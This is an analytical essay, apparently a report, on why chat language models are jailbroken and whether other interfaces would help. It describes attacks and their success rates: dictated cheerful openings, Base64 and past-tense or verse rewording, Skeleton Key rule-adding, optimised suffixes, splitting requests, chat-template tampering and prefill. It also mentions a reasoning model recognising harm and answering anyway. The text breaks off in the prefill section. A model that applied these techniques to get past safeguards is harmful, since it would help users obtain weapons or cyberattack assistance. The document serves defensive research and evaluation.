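# Jailbreaking of chat interfaces: why conversation makes language models easier to misuse, and whether other interfaces would help

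## What a chat model is and what counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Most people use these models through a chat window, where they type a message, read the answer and type again. Anyone who plans to release a model to the public, or has to judge someone else's deployment, must decide whether it should offer open chat and, if so, with what safeguards. That decision depends largely on how much of the misuse comes from the conversation and how much from the underlying model, two sources that people easily confuse.

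### The first week of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free preview on 30 November 2022. Its launch post (OpenAI, 2022) warned that the model would sometimes follow harmful instructions despite efforts to make it refuse, and asked users to report problems. By the end of the day users had found several ways past the refusals, which *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* collected. Four days after the launch, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) described in *A new AI game* a game of asking the model directly for ideas for crimes and, when it refused, trying to persuade it. He suggested asking on behalf of a novel's villains, or imagining a world with its morals reversed. MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* reported that by the following spring a "cottage industry" of such attempts had grown up on sites like Reddit, and that one common trick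 was to have the chatbot play a different AI without rules.

So many people could try because it was free and took no skill beyond writing a sentence. Willison thought ChatGPT was by far the most accessible interface to this kind of model, especially compared with the GPT-3 Playground, OpenAI's earlier web page for experimenting with its models. According to an account that Willison (2023) reposted, some OpenAI staff bet on how many users ChatGPT would have in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but the company's president said it had a million within five days.

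That week is weak evidence about the effect of conversation, though, because the price, the ease of use, the publicity and the dialogue format all changed at once, and the refusals gave people something to beat. While writing the post, Willison also came across a small counterexample, in which a tool produced a list of crimes without a conversation or a trick. The editor had GitHub Copilot switched on, which suggests how to finish whatever the user is typing. When Willison began a sentence introducing a list of crimes, Copilot supplied a silly one: stealing a car, driving it into a building, then stealing the building.

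### How a text predictor comes to refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text of n tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(next token | token 1, token 2, …, token n)

The surrounding software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. It repeats this until it picks a token that means "stop". The operator's words, the user's words and the model's own earlier words all go to the right of the bar in the formula, which has no separate place to record who wrote what.

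Training on large amounts of ordinary text produces a model that continues documents. If given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as if the text were a quiz. Developers therefore add a second stage of training. For ChatGPT, OpenAI had human trainers write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. It mixed these with data from InstructGPT, an earlier model trained to follow single instructions, and trained the model to imitate the combined data. Trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message, and OpenAI trained a "reward model" to predict the rankings. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the chat model to favour answers that the reward model scored highly.

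OpenAI's launch post illustrates the difference with a harmless prompt about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT cheerfully described the visit. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, then offered to pretend he had come in 2015 and described the visit.

Refusal training uses the same methods. The examples now include harmful requests that the assistant declines, and the rankings put declining above complying. This makes the words that begin a refusal much more likely after certain kinds of request, but the program contains no list of forbidden subjects. OpenAI admitted at launch that small changes of wording could decide whether ChatGPT answered a question or said it did not know, and there was little reason to expect refusals to be more consistent. Willison guessed that same week that nobody would be able to close such gaps completely. His guess still looked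 right in 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it suspected perfect resistance was still out of reach for every provider.

A refusal may not come from the chat model itself. Many providers also run a classifier safeguard, a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones. ChatGPT had such a filter at launch, and OpenAI expected it to miss some harmful content and flag some harmless content. With Claude Fable 5, a June 2026 model, blocked requests are answered by an older Claude model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An outside tester may therefore struggle to tell which layer blocked a request or which model replied.

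### One conversation as the model reads it

The model takes in a single text, so a chat template turns the conversation into one, using fixed markers to label each part as the operator's, the user's or the assistant's. The operator's part, called the system prompt, usually comes first. It contains instructions from whoever runs the product, such as what the assistant is for, what tone to take and which subjects to avoid. Secrets in the system prompt are poorly protected. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its own chat products and does not consider it a security risk when its models reveal them.

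A garden shop has an assistant on its website. A customer asks when to plant tulips, reads the answer, and then asks how deep. For its second answer, the model receives a single string. The string starts with a marker that opens the operator's part, followed by "You help customers of a garden shop." Next come a marker that opens the user's turn and "When do I plant tulips?", then a marker that opens the assistant's turn and "In autumn, before the ground freezes.", then the user's marker again and "How deep?" The string ends with the assistant's marker. (Most templates also mark where each part ends.) The model continues from that last marker, and the customer sees the words it adds.

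"How deep?" means nothing by itself. The model can answer because the software sends the whole history again, so the string still mentions tulips. If each exchange adds 200 tokens, the tenth answer depends on about 2,000 tokens, and the model processes about 11,000 over the ten answers. Providers store intermediate results to reduce computing costs, but each answer still depends on the whole history. Product features that "remember" earlier chats typically work the same way, by adding more text to the string.

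Everything said earlier in a conversation, including by the model, helps determine whether the model refuses the next request. Willison noticed that when the game opened with a blunt request for crimes, the model refused and was harder to trick afterwards, with its refusal now part of the text. Once the model had started to play along, it would go along with worse requests. These are one player's impressions, reported without counts. The markers that label the operator's and user's parts are also just text, and a model gives the operator's part more weight only to the extent that it was trained to.

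### What counts as a jailbreak, and when it matters

Anthropic defines jailbreaks slightly more broadly, as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, so fooling the separate classifier also counts. What counts as a jailbreak became important in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with heavy safeguards against helping cyberattackers. Researchers at Amazon got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew Fable 5 from everyone. It restored the model on 1 July, after the government lifted the order.

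The security expert Katie Moussouris read the report behind the order. By her account, which Willison quotes, Fable 5 refused to review some code for security issues but complied when the researchers asked it to fix the code, and they then did further work by hand. Moussouris denied that this was a bypass, because defenders find and fix flaws every day. Anthropic classed it as a minor jailbreak. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and the company had deliberately set its classifiers to block a broad range of requests that were probably innocent, so getting one of those requests through gained little. Anthropic's description seems better, because a reworded request did get help that the safeguards had just withheld, whether or not that help was dangerous.

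A jailbreak is more dangerous when it works on many requests. A universal jailbreak is one method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing safeguards with the leading labs, Xander Davies compares it to a recipe that keeps producing accurate, harmful information through a process of many steps, and distinguishes it from a model saying something toxic once. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Research described in AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two other frontier models, out of four tested, by combining simple, public techniques.

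Jailbreaks also differ in what the answer lets somebody do. Much of what people extracted from ChatGPT in its first months was embarrassing, such as racist statements, conspiracy theories and tips on shoplifting. That can hurt a company, and some of it hurts readers, but developers keep their strongest measures for other cases. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, focuses on help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and help with sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Anthropic's list of prohibited cyber uses includes ransomware, malware development and the sabotage of power, water or medical devices. Fraud that involves no hacking is not on that list, though the operator of a consumer product may well see more of it than of anything listed.

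How serious a jailbreak is also depends on what the attacker could get elsewhere. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it before then would have been very serious. The same output today scores zero on Anthropic's draft severity scale, because every scanner detects the flaw. Ferreira (2026) reported in November, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed its own rating system, which also grades capability gain.

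People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, and a 2023 article in MIT Technology Review used the second term for both. The two differ in who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the victims are the people the user then harms with the model's help. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the victim is the model's own user or operator. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, added a line of white text to a personal web page asking Bing's chatbot to mention cows, and a model later produced a biography noting that Narayanan had won no awards for work with cows. The security researcher Kai Greshake demonstrated a harmful use of hidden instructions. When a visitor opened Greshake's page with the Bing chatbot running in the browser, the chatbot posed as a Microsoft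 employee and used a sales pitch to try to get the visitor's credit card details.

Willison (2024), who popularised the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it for jailbreaks. According to *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, he calls an attack prompt injection when an application joins a developer's trusted prompt to someone else's untrusted text. By that test, a customer who talks the garden shop's assistant into ignoring its system prompt is doing prompt injection. For judging misuse, it helps more to look at what the customer gets. A poem is a nuisance for the shop but not a jailbreak, because nobody trained the model to refuse poems. Working malware would be a jailbreak whatever the system prompt said, because the model was trained to refuse to write it.

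### Three ways to reach the same model

The garden shop's customer sees only a text box. Other people can reach the same model through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests directly. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a model, for anyone to download and run. These routes differ in who controls each part of the string and the software around it.

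| Part | Chat app | API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages | User | Caller | User |
| System prompt | Operator | Caller | User |
| Earlier answers in the history | Operator's record | Caller, where the API accepts a history | User |
| First words of the next answer | Model | Caller, where the provider allows it | User |
| Template markers | Operator or provider | Usually the provider | User |
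| Classifier safeguards | Operator or provider | Provider, plus any the caller adds | User, who can leave them out |
| Refusal training | Developer | Developer, unless the provider sells further training | User, who can train it away |

An API caller commonly sends the whole labelled history with each request, and the conversation in it may never have taken place. Some APIs also offer prefill, which lets the caller write the opening words of the model's answer. Anthropic's report on its May 2025 Claude 4 models, quoted by Willison, found that attackers could sometimes draw out harmful behaviour by making the model appear to have already begun a harmful answer. This was possible through the API but not in the chat app. The same report described an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4 that complied too readily with harmful system prompts, which API customers write but chat users do not.

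When users download a model's weights, they run the model themselves, and the developer can't see their conversations or end them, even if a government orders it to. A developer can cut off access to a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and a script that Willison had left calling the API lost access at 9:59 the same evening.

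A company that builds a public product on an API is in the middle of the table. It is the caller, so it writes the system prompt and decides how much of the string its customers can fill in. It can limit them to a single question about tulips. A person who wants to use the model for something else can still open an API account, if the provider accepts them, and write their own system prompt.

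## Finding out why a trained refusal gives way

The garden shop's customer controls only the words of a message. In 2023 that was enough to defeat the refusals of the best available models. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, studied attackers in that position, who could reword a request but could not alter the system prompt or the conversation history. They traced the attackers' success to two gaps in how developers train models, which they named competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Much later work on jailbreaks starts from these two causes. Neither is obviously connected with conversation, so they are a good test of how much the chat format contributes to jailbreaking.

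### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a message that makes them conflict. *Jailbroken* describes an attack in which the attacker tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase. The instruction is harmless by itself, and training discourages models from declining harmless instructions. Once the phrase is in the text, a refusal becomes unlikely because enthusiastic agreement is rarely followed by a refusal in the next sentence, so the model goes on to answer. In another attack, the attacker forbids the apologies and stock words that refusals contain, which pushes the model towards openings that normally begin an answer.

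Wei and colleagues think this conflict is part of the training objective itself. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning, it maximised roughly

reward − β × (drift from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to ordinary text)

where β and γ are weights that the developer chooses. Refusals earn their credit in the first term. The other two keep the model close to the text predictor it started as, and a refusal that reads oddly after the preceding words does badly on both. A bigger model trained on the same objective faces the same trade-off.

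Mismatched generalisation happens because the first stage of training covers a much wider range of text than refusal training does. A model can learn from the web to read Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits, even if its refusal training includes no requests written that way. It can then decode and answer a harmful request in Base64, but its training to refuse may not carry over.

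To test the idea, the researchers tried 30 methods, including an unaltered request as a control, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The 32 harmful requests came from the two companies' own red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), so the refusal training should have covered them. The researchers labelled the answers by hand.

| What the message did | Cause | GPT-4 answered | Claude v1.3 answered |
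|---|---|---|---|
| Asked plainly | None | 3% | 0% |
| Dictated a cheerful opening | Competing objectives | 22% | 0% |
| Dictated a neutral greeting instead | Control | 6% | 0% |
| Banned the wording of refusals | Competing objectives | 25% | 16% |
| Gave the same rules in reverse | Control | 0% | 0% |
| Used Base64 for request and answer | Mismatched generalisation | 34% | 38% |
| Combined several methods | Both | 94% | 81% |
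| Best of 28 attacks for each request | Both | 100% | 100% |

The controls matter more than the high success rates at the bottom. Reversing the rules kept the message's length and layout similar but removed the effect, so the effect came from the content of the instructions. This evidence is weak, though, because with only 32 requests, 22% against 6% is seven requests against two. The evidence for the combined attacks is stronger. On a further 317 requests, the best of three attacks succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. An answer counted as a success if it was on topic, even if it was inaccurate.

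Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them. However, it also refused a harmless request framed as role-play, and other kinds of attack still worked on it. Base64 attacks almost never worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the three models, because it could not read the encoding. GPT-4's greater ability made it more vulnerable to them. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be about as capable as the model they protect, since a filter cannot detect harmful content in a message it is unable to decode.

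### Looking for the causes inside a model

All three models are long out of date. Their weights were never public, so the researchers could only infer the causes from the models' behaviour. Others have since looked for those causes inside small open-weight models.

In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) came close to locating competing objectives in separate parts of a model. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, in two models of about seven billion parameters. They switched heads off during an attack, and called a head a safety head if the attack then succeeded more often and a continuation head if it succeeded less often. In Llama 2, an older Meta model, the attack worked 16% of the time on one set of harmful requests. Amplifying two continuation heads fivefold raised that to 64%,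 and amplifying three safety heads by the same factor cut it to 4%. The attack was a special one that moves text outside the user's part of the chat template, and the models wrote only 32 tokens per answer, so the judge saw little more than the start of each answer.

*HARC* (2026) describes two separate signals inside a model, one tracking whether a request is harmful and the other whether the model will refuse. The signals diverge in some layers, and this pattern recurred in five model families. An attack could therefore suppress the refusal even though the model still recognizes the harm.

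Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested this with requests wrapped in a fictional scenario. They wrote a harmless twin for each harmful request, on the same topic and in the same form, and recorded the model's internal state for both. Call the average difference between the twins r when the requests are plain, and δ when they are wrapped. The score

ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

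is near 1 if the wrapping leaves the difference as strong as before, and near 0 if little of it remains in the original direction. Where the model read the request, the difference stayed strong. At the tokens that mark the start of the answer, it had weakened. When the researchers edited the internal states to undo selected changes, refusals came back, so the weakening helped to cause the failure and did not merely accompany it. In these cases the model registered the harm, but too little of that information reached the point where it chose its first words.

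*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that ordinary refusal training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. This explains why dictating the opening of an answer (prefill) is so effective, because a model that gets past those words without refusing has little further training to stop it. The weakness may be a result of current training methods rather than an unavoidable limit. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged training method that suppressed unsafe wording between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. The resulting models also resisted prefill better.

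I would not lean on any single one of these mechanisms, though.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, classes explanations of why trained refusals give way as hypotheses about particular models and interventions. The models whose internals researchers can examine are also far smaller than the ones the public uses.

### Messages that rewrite the rules or invent a setting

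Some attacks work mainly by giving the model a competing instruction. Microsoft published a clear case in June 2024, in *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique*. The attacker asks the model to add a rule rather than drop its existing ones. The new rule is to answer everything but put a warning before anything harmful. A model that accepts can then follow the new rule while appearing careful.

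In Microsoft's tests in April and May 2024, seven models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere complied fully with requests on subjects that included explosives and bioweapons. GPT-4 mostly resisted, except when the new rule was in the system prompt, where API users can put it. Microsoft gave no success rates, so nobody can compare the attack with others. Before publishing, Microsoft warned the other developers, changed its own assistants and added filters that look for the technique. It did not publish a retest, so it is unclear whether the attack works on current models.

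Fictional and hypothetical framing gives the model a legitimate-looking task, such as analysing a story, that includes the harmful content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested a very simple version in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* They had a model reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the future, up to 20 times each, and counted a success if any version got a harmful answer. Rewording raised the success rate from 1% to 61% on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only from 0% to 5% on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

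*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) reports that a single narrative design, used without any adjustment, had some success on every model family tested. The paper attributes this to both causes, because the task looks legitimate enough to compete with refusing and the narrative form is unlike the requests in refusal training. That explanation seems right, and it is a reason not to assign every attack to only one of the two causes.

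### Requests in a form that refusal training missed

Rewording a request can be enough to overcome a refusal, without any extra instruction. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion rephrased the same 100 requests as past-tense questions about what people used to do, the attack success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% to 57% on the first try and 88% within 20 tries. Under a stricter judge, the 20-try figure was 65%. The rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had resisted future-tense rewording, reached 53%.

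The attack success rate reached 78% on OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons before answering. In successful attacks, summaries of the model's reasoning often showed it recognizing that the request might be harmful, then treating it as a question about history and answering anyway. Many of those answers were less specific than an attacker would want.

Training can close this particular gap. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo further training on past-tense requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary conversations:

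| Share of refusals in the extra training | Past-tense attack success | Borderline but harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The middle rows matter most to anyone running a product. A small amount of the added training data removed most of the problem with few wrongful refusals, but removing the rest meant refusing about a fifth of the borderline requests that deserved an answer. More varied training data might improve this trade-off. Even so, developers have to think of the past tense before they can train against it, and researchers were still building defences against tense changes in 2026.

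Encodings and foreign languages exploit the same gap, but they work less often than they once did. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, put the success rate of encodings used alone at 5% to 15%, though they do not explain how they arrived at that range. In a 2025 test that translated requests into six languages, GPT-4o gave harmful answers only about 12% of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still lists languages that are uncommon in the training data as a way past safeguards.

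Verse has done much better. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, had a model turn 1,200 harmful requests into poems and sent each poem once, with no follow-up, to 25 models. Harmful answers rose from 8% for the prose versions to 43% for the poems. The average hides enormous differences between developers:

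| Developer | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2% | 5% |
| OpenAI | 2% | 9% |
| Meta | 8% | 47% |
| Google | 9% | 66% |
| DeepSeek | 10% | 72% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 even did slightly better against verse than against prose. So the severity of mismatched generalisation varies between models, and some developers had closed most of this gap by late 2025. The judges, three open-weight models with human checks on a sample, counted willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, so some of the successful attacks may have produced little usable content. Bisconti and colleagues also found that smaller models in a family tended to refuse more. They suggest that a small model may fail to understand the request in a poem, which would be the same problem GPT-3.5 Turbo had with Base64. However, the results for GPT-5 and the smallest model in its family differed by only two of the 20 hand-written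 poems.

Combining methods still works, as it did in 2023, but the recent evidence is weaker than it first appears. Shida and colleagues attacked gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Asking it to contrast good and bad answers worked in one of the seven categories of harm they tried (14.3%), and adding an expert role and a demand for self-assessment raised that to five (71.4%). The expert role made no difference when the prompt already included the self-assessment, and they did not test the self-assessment alone. They believe the extra tasks use up capacity that the model needs for judging safety, but they did not measure this.

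### Strings that a computer finds by search

In July 2023 Zou, Fredrikson and colleagues showed that nobody needs to think of the wording at all. As Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* explains, they had a computer search for a string s to add to the end of a harmful request, so as to maximise

P(agreeable opening | request + s)

The search starts from a random string. It uses the model's internal numbers to pick about a hundred promising replacements for each token, tries them, keeps the one that most raises the probability that the model will begin by agreeing, and repeats. The resulting string looks like gibberish. It works because a model that has begun by agreeing seldom goes on to refuse.

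The search needs a model's weights, so the team ran it on open models. The strings it found also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude. Nicholas Carlini, a co-author, suggested that this happens because all these models are trained on large amounts of the same internet text.

Gibberish does not fit neatly under either of the original causes. Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, add a third, lack of robustness: refusal training covers the subject, but so thinly that a small disturbance makes the model answer. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) offers some evidence of how this happens. It found that the strings dominate the model's attention in the few tokens before the answer begins, crowding out the harmful request. The strings that work on the most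 requests have the strongest effect. Damping this effect weakened the attack with little harm to the model's usefulness.

Old strings work less well on newer models. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried strings made for another model, they got harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo 47% of the time and from the newer GPT-4o 1% of the time. A filter can also catch gibberish strings by measuring how improbable the text is. But the method has remained useful for longer than the first strings it produced, because within months of the original work other researchers had produced readable strings that pass such a filter.

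### Harmful requests in harmless-looking parts

Someone who wants dangerous instructions can ask for them piece by piece. *Speak Easy* (Chan, Ri and colleagues, ICML 2025) tested whether people without technical skill could do this just by asking follow-up questions and writing in many languages, as chatbot users ordinarily do.

Their program had the model break a harmful request into three smaller questions. It translated each question into six languages, including English, Chinese, Zulu and Thai, and translated the answers back. Two other models then picked the most useful answer to each question, and the program combined the three answers. The researchers ran this on GPT-4o and two open-weight models, using four collections of harmful requests.

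They scored the results in two ways. One was the usual attack success rate, with GPT-4o as the judge. The other, HarmScore, is zero for a refusal and otherwise

√(actionability × informativeness)

with both qualities on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose these two after 20 people had rated 160 versions of harmful answers, and clear steps and relevant detail turned out to matter much more than brevity or coherence. On GPT-4o the average success rate rose from 9% to 56%, and HarmScore from 0.18 to 0.76. Across all the models and methods they tried, including attacks that they combined with their own, Chan and colleagues report average increases of 0.319 in success rate and 0.426 in HarmScore.

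To see which ingredient mattered, they removed them in turn, on GPT-4o and one collection of 200 requests:

| Version | Attack success rate | HarmScore |
|---|---|---|
| Six languages, no splitting | 11.5% | 0.154 |
| Three questions, English only | 43.0% | 0.489 |
| Three questions, six languages | 56.0% | 0.779 |
| Five questions, six languages | 69.0% | 0.732 |

Splitting the requests accounted for most of the drop in refusals. GPT-4o refused 81% of the unsplit requests in six languages, but once the program split them, it refused any part of only 1.5%. The evidence mostly supports the claim about skill too. An ordinary user does not have specially trained models to pick the best answers, but picking at random still gave a success rate of 49.5%. The study does not establish whether the instructions would work. HarmScore prioritizes relevance over correctness, and it agreed with human judgements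 of harm no better than the GPT-4o judge did.

Splitting also fits the two causes poorly. Each question may be one that the model ought to answer, so the refusal training has not necessarily failed on any of them. The model doesn't see the purpose that connects them. This makes splitting hard to train away, because a model that refused every innocent-looking part would refuse many innocent people.

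### How much of this needs a conversation

Very little of this depends on conversation. The attacks in *Jailbroken* used single messages, as did those that put requests in the past tense or in verse. A text box that takes one request, returns one answer and forgets both would be vulnerable to the same attacks if it used the same model.

The styles do differ in what else they require:

| Attack style | Extra instructions to the model | More than one submission |
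|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the rules | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Fictional or hypothetical framing | Often | No |
| Change of language, encoding, tense or style | Not necessarily | No |
| Optimised string | No, but room for odd characters | No |
| Splitting into parts | No | Yes |

Skeleton Key may not need a conversation. Microsoft calls it a multi-turn technique, but in its published example the user puts the new rule and the request in the same message after an initial refusal. A user who splits a request into several questions needs several answers, but not necessarily a shared history. *Speak Easy* combined answers outside the model, often from different languages, so an interface without memory would be enough as long as each question made sense alone.

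Both kinds of attack require free text, so neither is possible if customers can only choose plants and planting months from a menu. Attacks that exploit competing objectives require instructions that the model will follow. They would be much less effective if a product could make the model treat the customer's words only as material, such as a sentence to translate, but nothing guarantees this separation when everything reaches the model as a single string. Attacks that exploit mismatched generalisation don't need separate instructions, because the request itself can be worded unusually.

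The second cause also appears outside chat. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) describes systems that learned by imitating either a safe or an unsafe teacher. Some steered simulated quadcopters, and others were language models doing customer-records work. Students of safe and unsafe teachers copied them about equally well on the training tasks, but safe behaviour carried over to new tasks considerably less well than unsafe behaviour.

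None of these researchers tested one model on the same requests with and without a conversation, so their results show that a jailbreak can work without a conversation but not how much a conversation adds. They also show that removing the conversation is not the same as limiting attempts. The past-tense attack on GPT-4o succeeded on 57% of requests with one try and 88% with 20 separate tries. If every request had a 57% chance of success on each try, practically all of them would have succeeded within 20 tries, so rewording evidently did not work for some requests. For the rest, a one-shot interface that accepts another submission immediately gives the attacker the same 20 tries.

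## Checking who controls each part of the conversation text

Most of the attacks in the previous section fit inside the user's message. Attacks are much easier for someone who can also change the markers around that message or write the start of the model's answer. The software that assembles the conversation text determines whether a customer can do either, so an operator can often find out from the API documentation before trying any attacks.

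### Markers that bind the model but not the user

Developers train a chat model on conversations laid out in its chat template. As Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, pointed out, this teaches the model to keep to the format, but nothing makes the user keep to it. They write a prompt with a single question as

x = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

where ⊕ joins pieces of text, b and e are the markers that begin and end a turn, r₁ and r₂ are the labels for the user and the assistant, and m is the user's message. In an ordinary chat app, the user supplies only m.

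Jiang and colleagues describe two ways to abuse this. In a format mismatch, the attacker alters or leaves out some of the markers, so the model receives the same message in a layout it was not trained on. In a message overflow, the attacker adds some text, s, after the last label:

x′ = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂ ⊕ s

The model's slot now contains the beginning of an answer, which the model continues. Prefill does the same thing through an official feature.

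The researchers tried both attacks on eight models, using 520 harmful instructions. In these results the judge is Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe:

| Model | Asked normally | All markers removed | Text in the model's slot (best of three kinds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0% | 50% | 94% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0% | 13% | 36% |
| Vicuna (7B) | 4% | 40% | 95% |
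| Mistral (7B) | 23% | 56% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6% | 77% | 66% |
| Gemini Pro | 2% | Not possible | 91% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | Not possible | 83% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | Not possible | 48% |

These models are obsolete, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but the three gaps in the table are still instructive. Jiang and colleagues could not tamper with the markers on Gemini or Claude because those APIs gave callers no way to do it. The same APIs let callers write the beginning of the model's answer, and that attack worked.

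Controlling the markers also made other attacks more effective. On Llama 2, a program that automatically generates jailbreak prompts succeeded 7% of the time with the template intact and 83% of the time without the markers. In the paper's preliminary test on 50 instructions, leaving out the markers made the harmful answer about ten billion times as probable on average. This second result deserves less weight, because it mostly reflects how improbable the answer was to begin with, and a few extreme cases can dominate an average of ratios.

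### Why the first few words matter so much

The claim that refusal training is shallow rests on a measurement in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues. They took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to them. Then they went through each answer token by token, comparing what a refusal-trained model predicted next with what the original text predictor did. Their measure of the difference at position k is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

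D(k) = Σ P_trained(w) × log[P_trained(w) / P_base(w)]

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, and both probabilities depend on the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. If training changed nothing at that position, D(k) is zero. In Llama 2 and Google's Gemma it was high for the first few tokens and much lower after them. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model continued it much as the untrained one would have.

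A simple product explains how training can stop there:

P(harmful answer) = P(its first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

If the first factor is zero, the product is zero even if the second factor is 1, so ordinary training does little to change the second factor. People who write example refusals don't start them with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, the model soon starts nearly all its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, which leaves almost no harmful continuations to penalise. An attacker who supplies the first token therefore bypasses the only factor that training changed much.

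Controlling the first words of an answer can also make a model less likely to give harmful answers. Qi and colleagues took the base version of Llama 2, which had no refusal training, and started its answers with a few words of refusal. Harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the wording.

To fix this, they trained the model on what they call safety recovery examples. Each consists of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. Half the time k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number up to 100. They mixed 256 of these examples with harmless requests and the model's own earlier answers to them, to keep the model as helpful as before.

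| Attack on Llama 2 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| String found by computer search | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied settings for picking tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

After the extra training, a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down slightly from 51.8%. The training only halved the search attack's success rate, so shallow training probably doesn't fully explain why the strings it finds work, even though the search looks for strings that make the model open its reply agreeably.

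Customers who can pay to train a hosted model further can also control the first words of its answers. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. After six small updates to the weights, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its predictions for the first few tokens had changed most. When they heavily penalised changes to the first five tokens, the same kind of attack led to harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. The penalty barely affected training on a harmless dataset about writing database queries, where the model scored 98.5 with it and 99.1 without it for overlap with the wording of the reference answers. On a set of school maths problems, it lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. A provider that sells further training could impose such a penalty, but someone training downloaded weights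 would leave it out.

### Prefill against newer models

None of this has made prefill obsolete. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), from the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, tested 50 open-weight models from six providers. The researchers used 179 plainly harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tried 23 kinds of opening with five versions of each. An attack counted as a success only if two judge models agreed that it was one and one of them also rated the answer as strong practical help.

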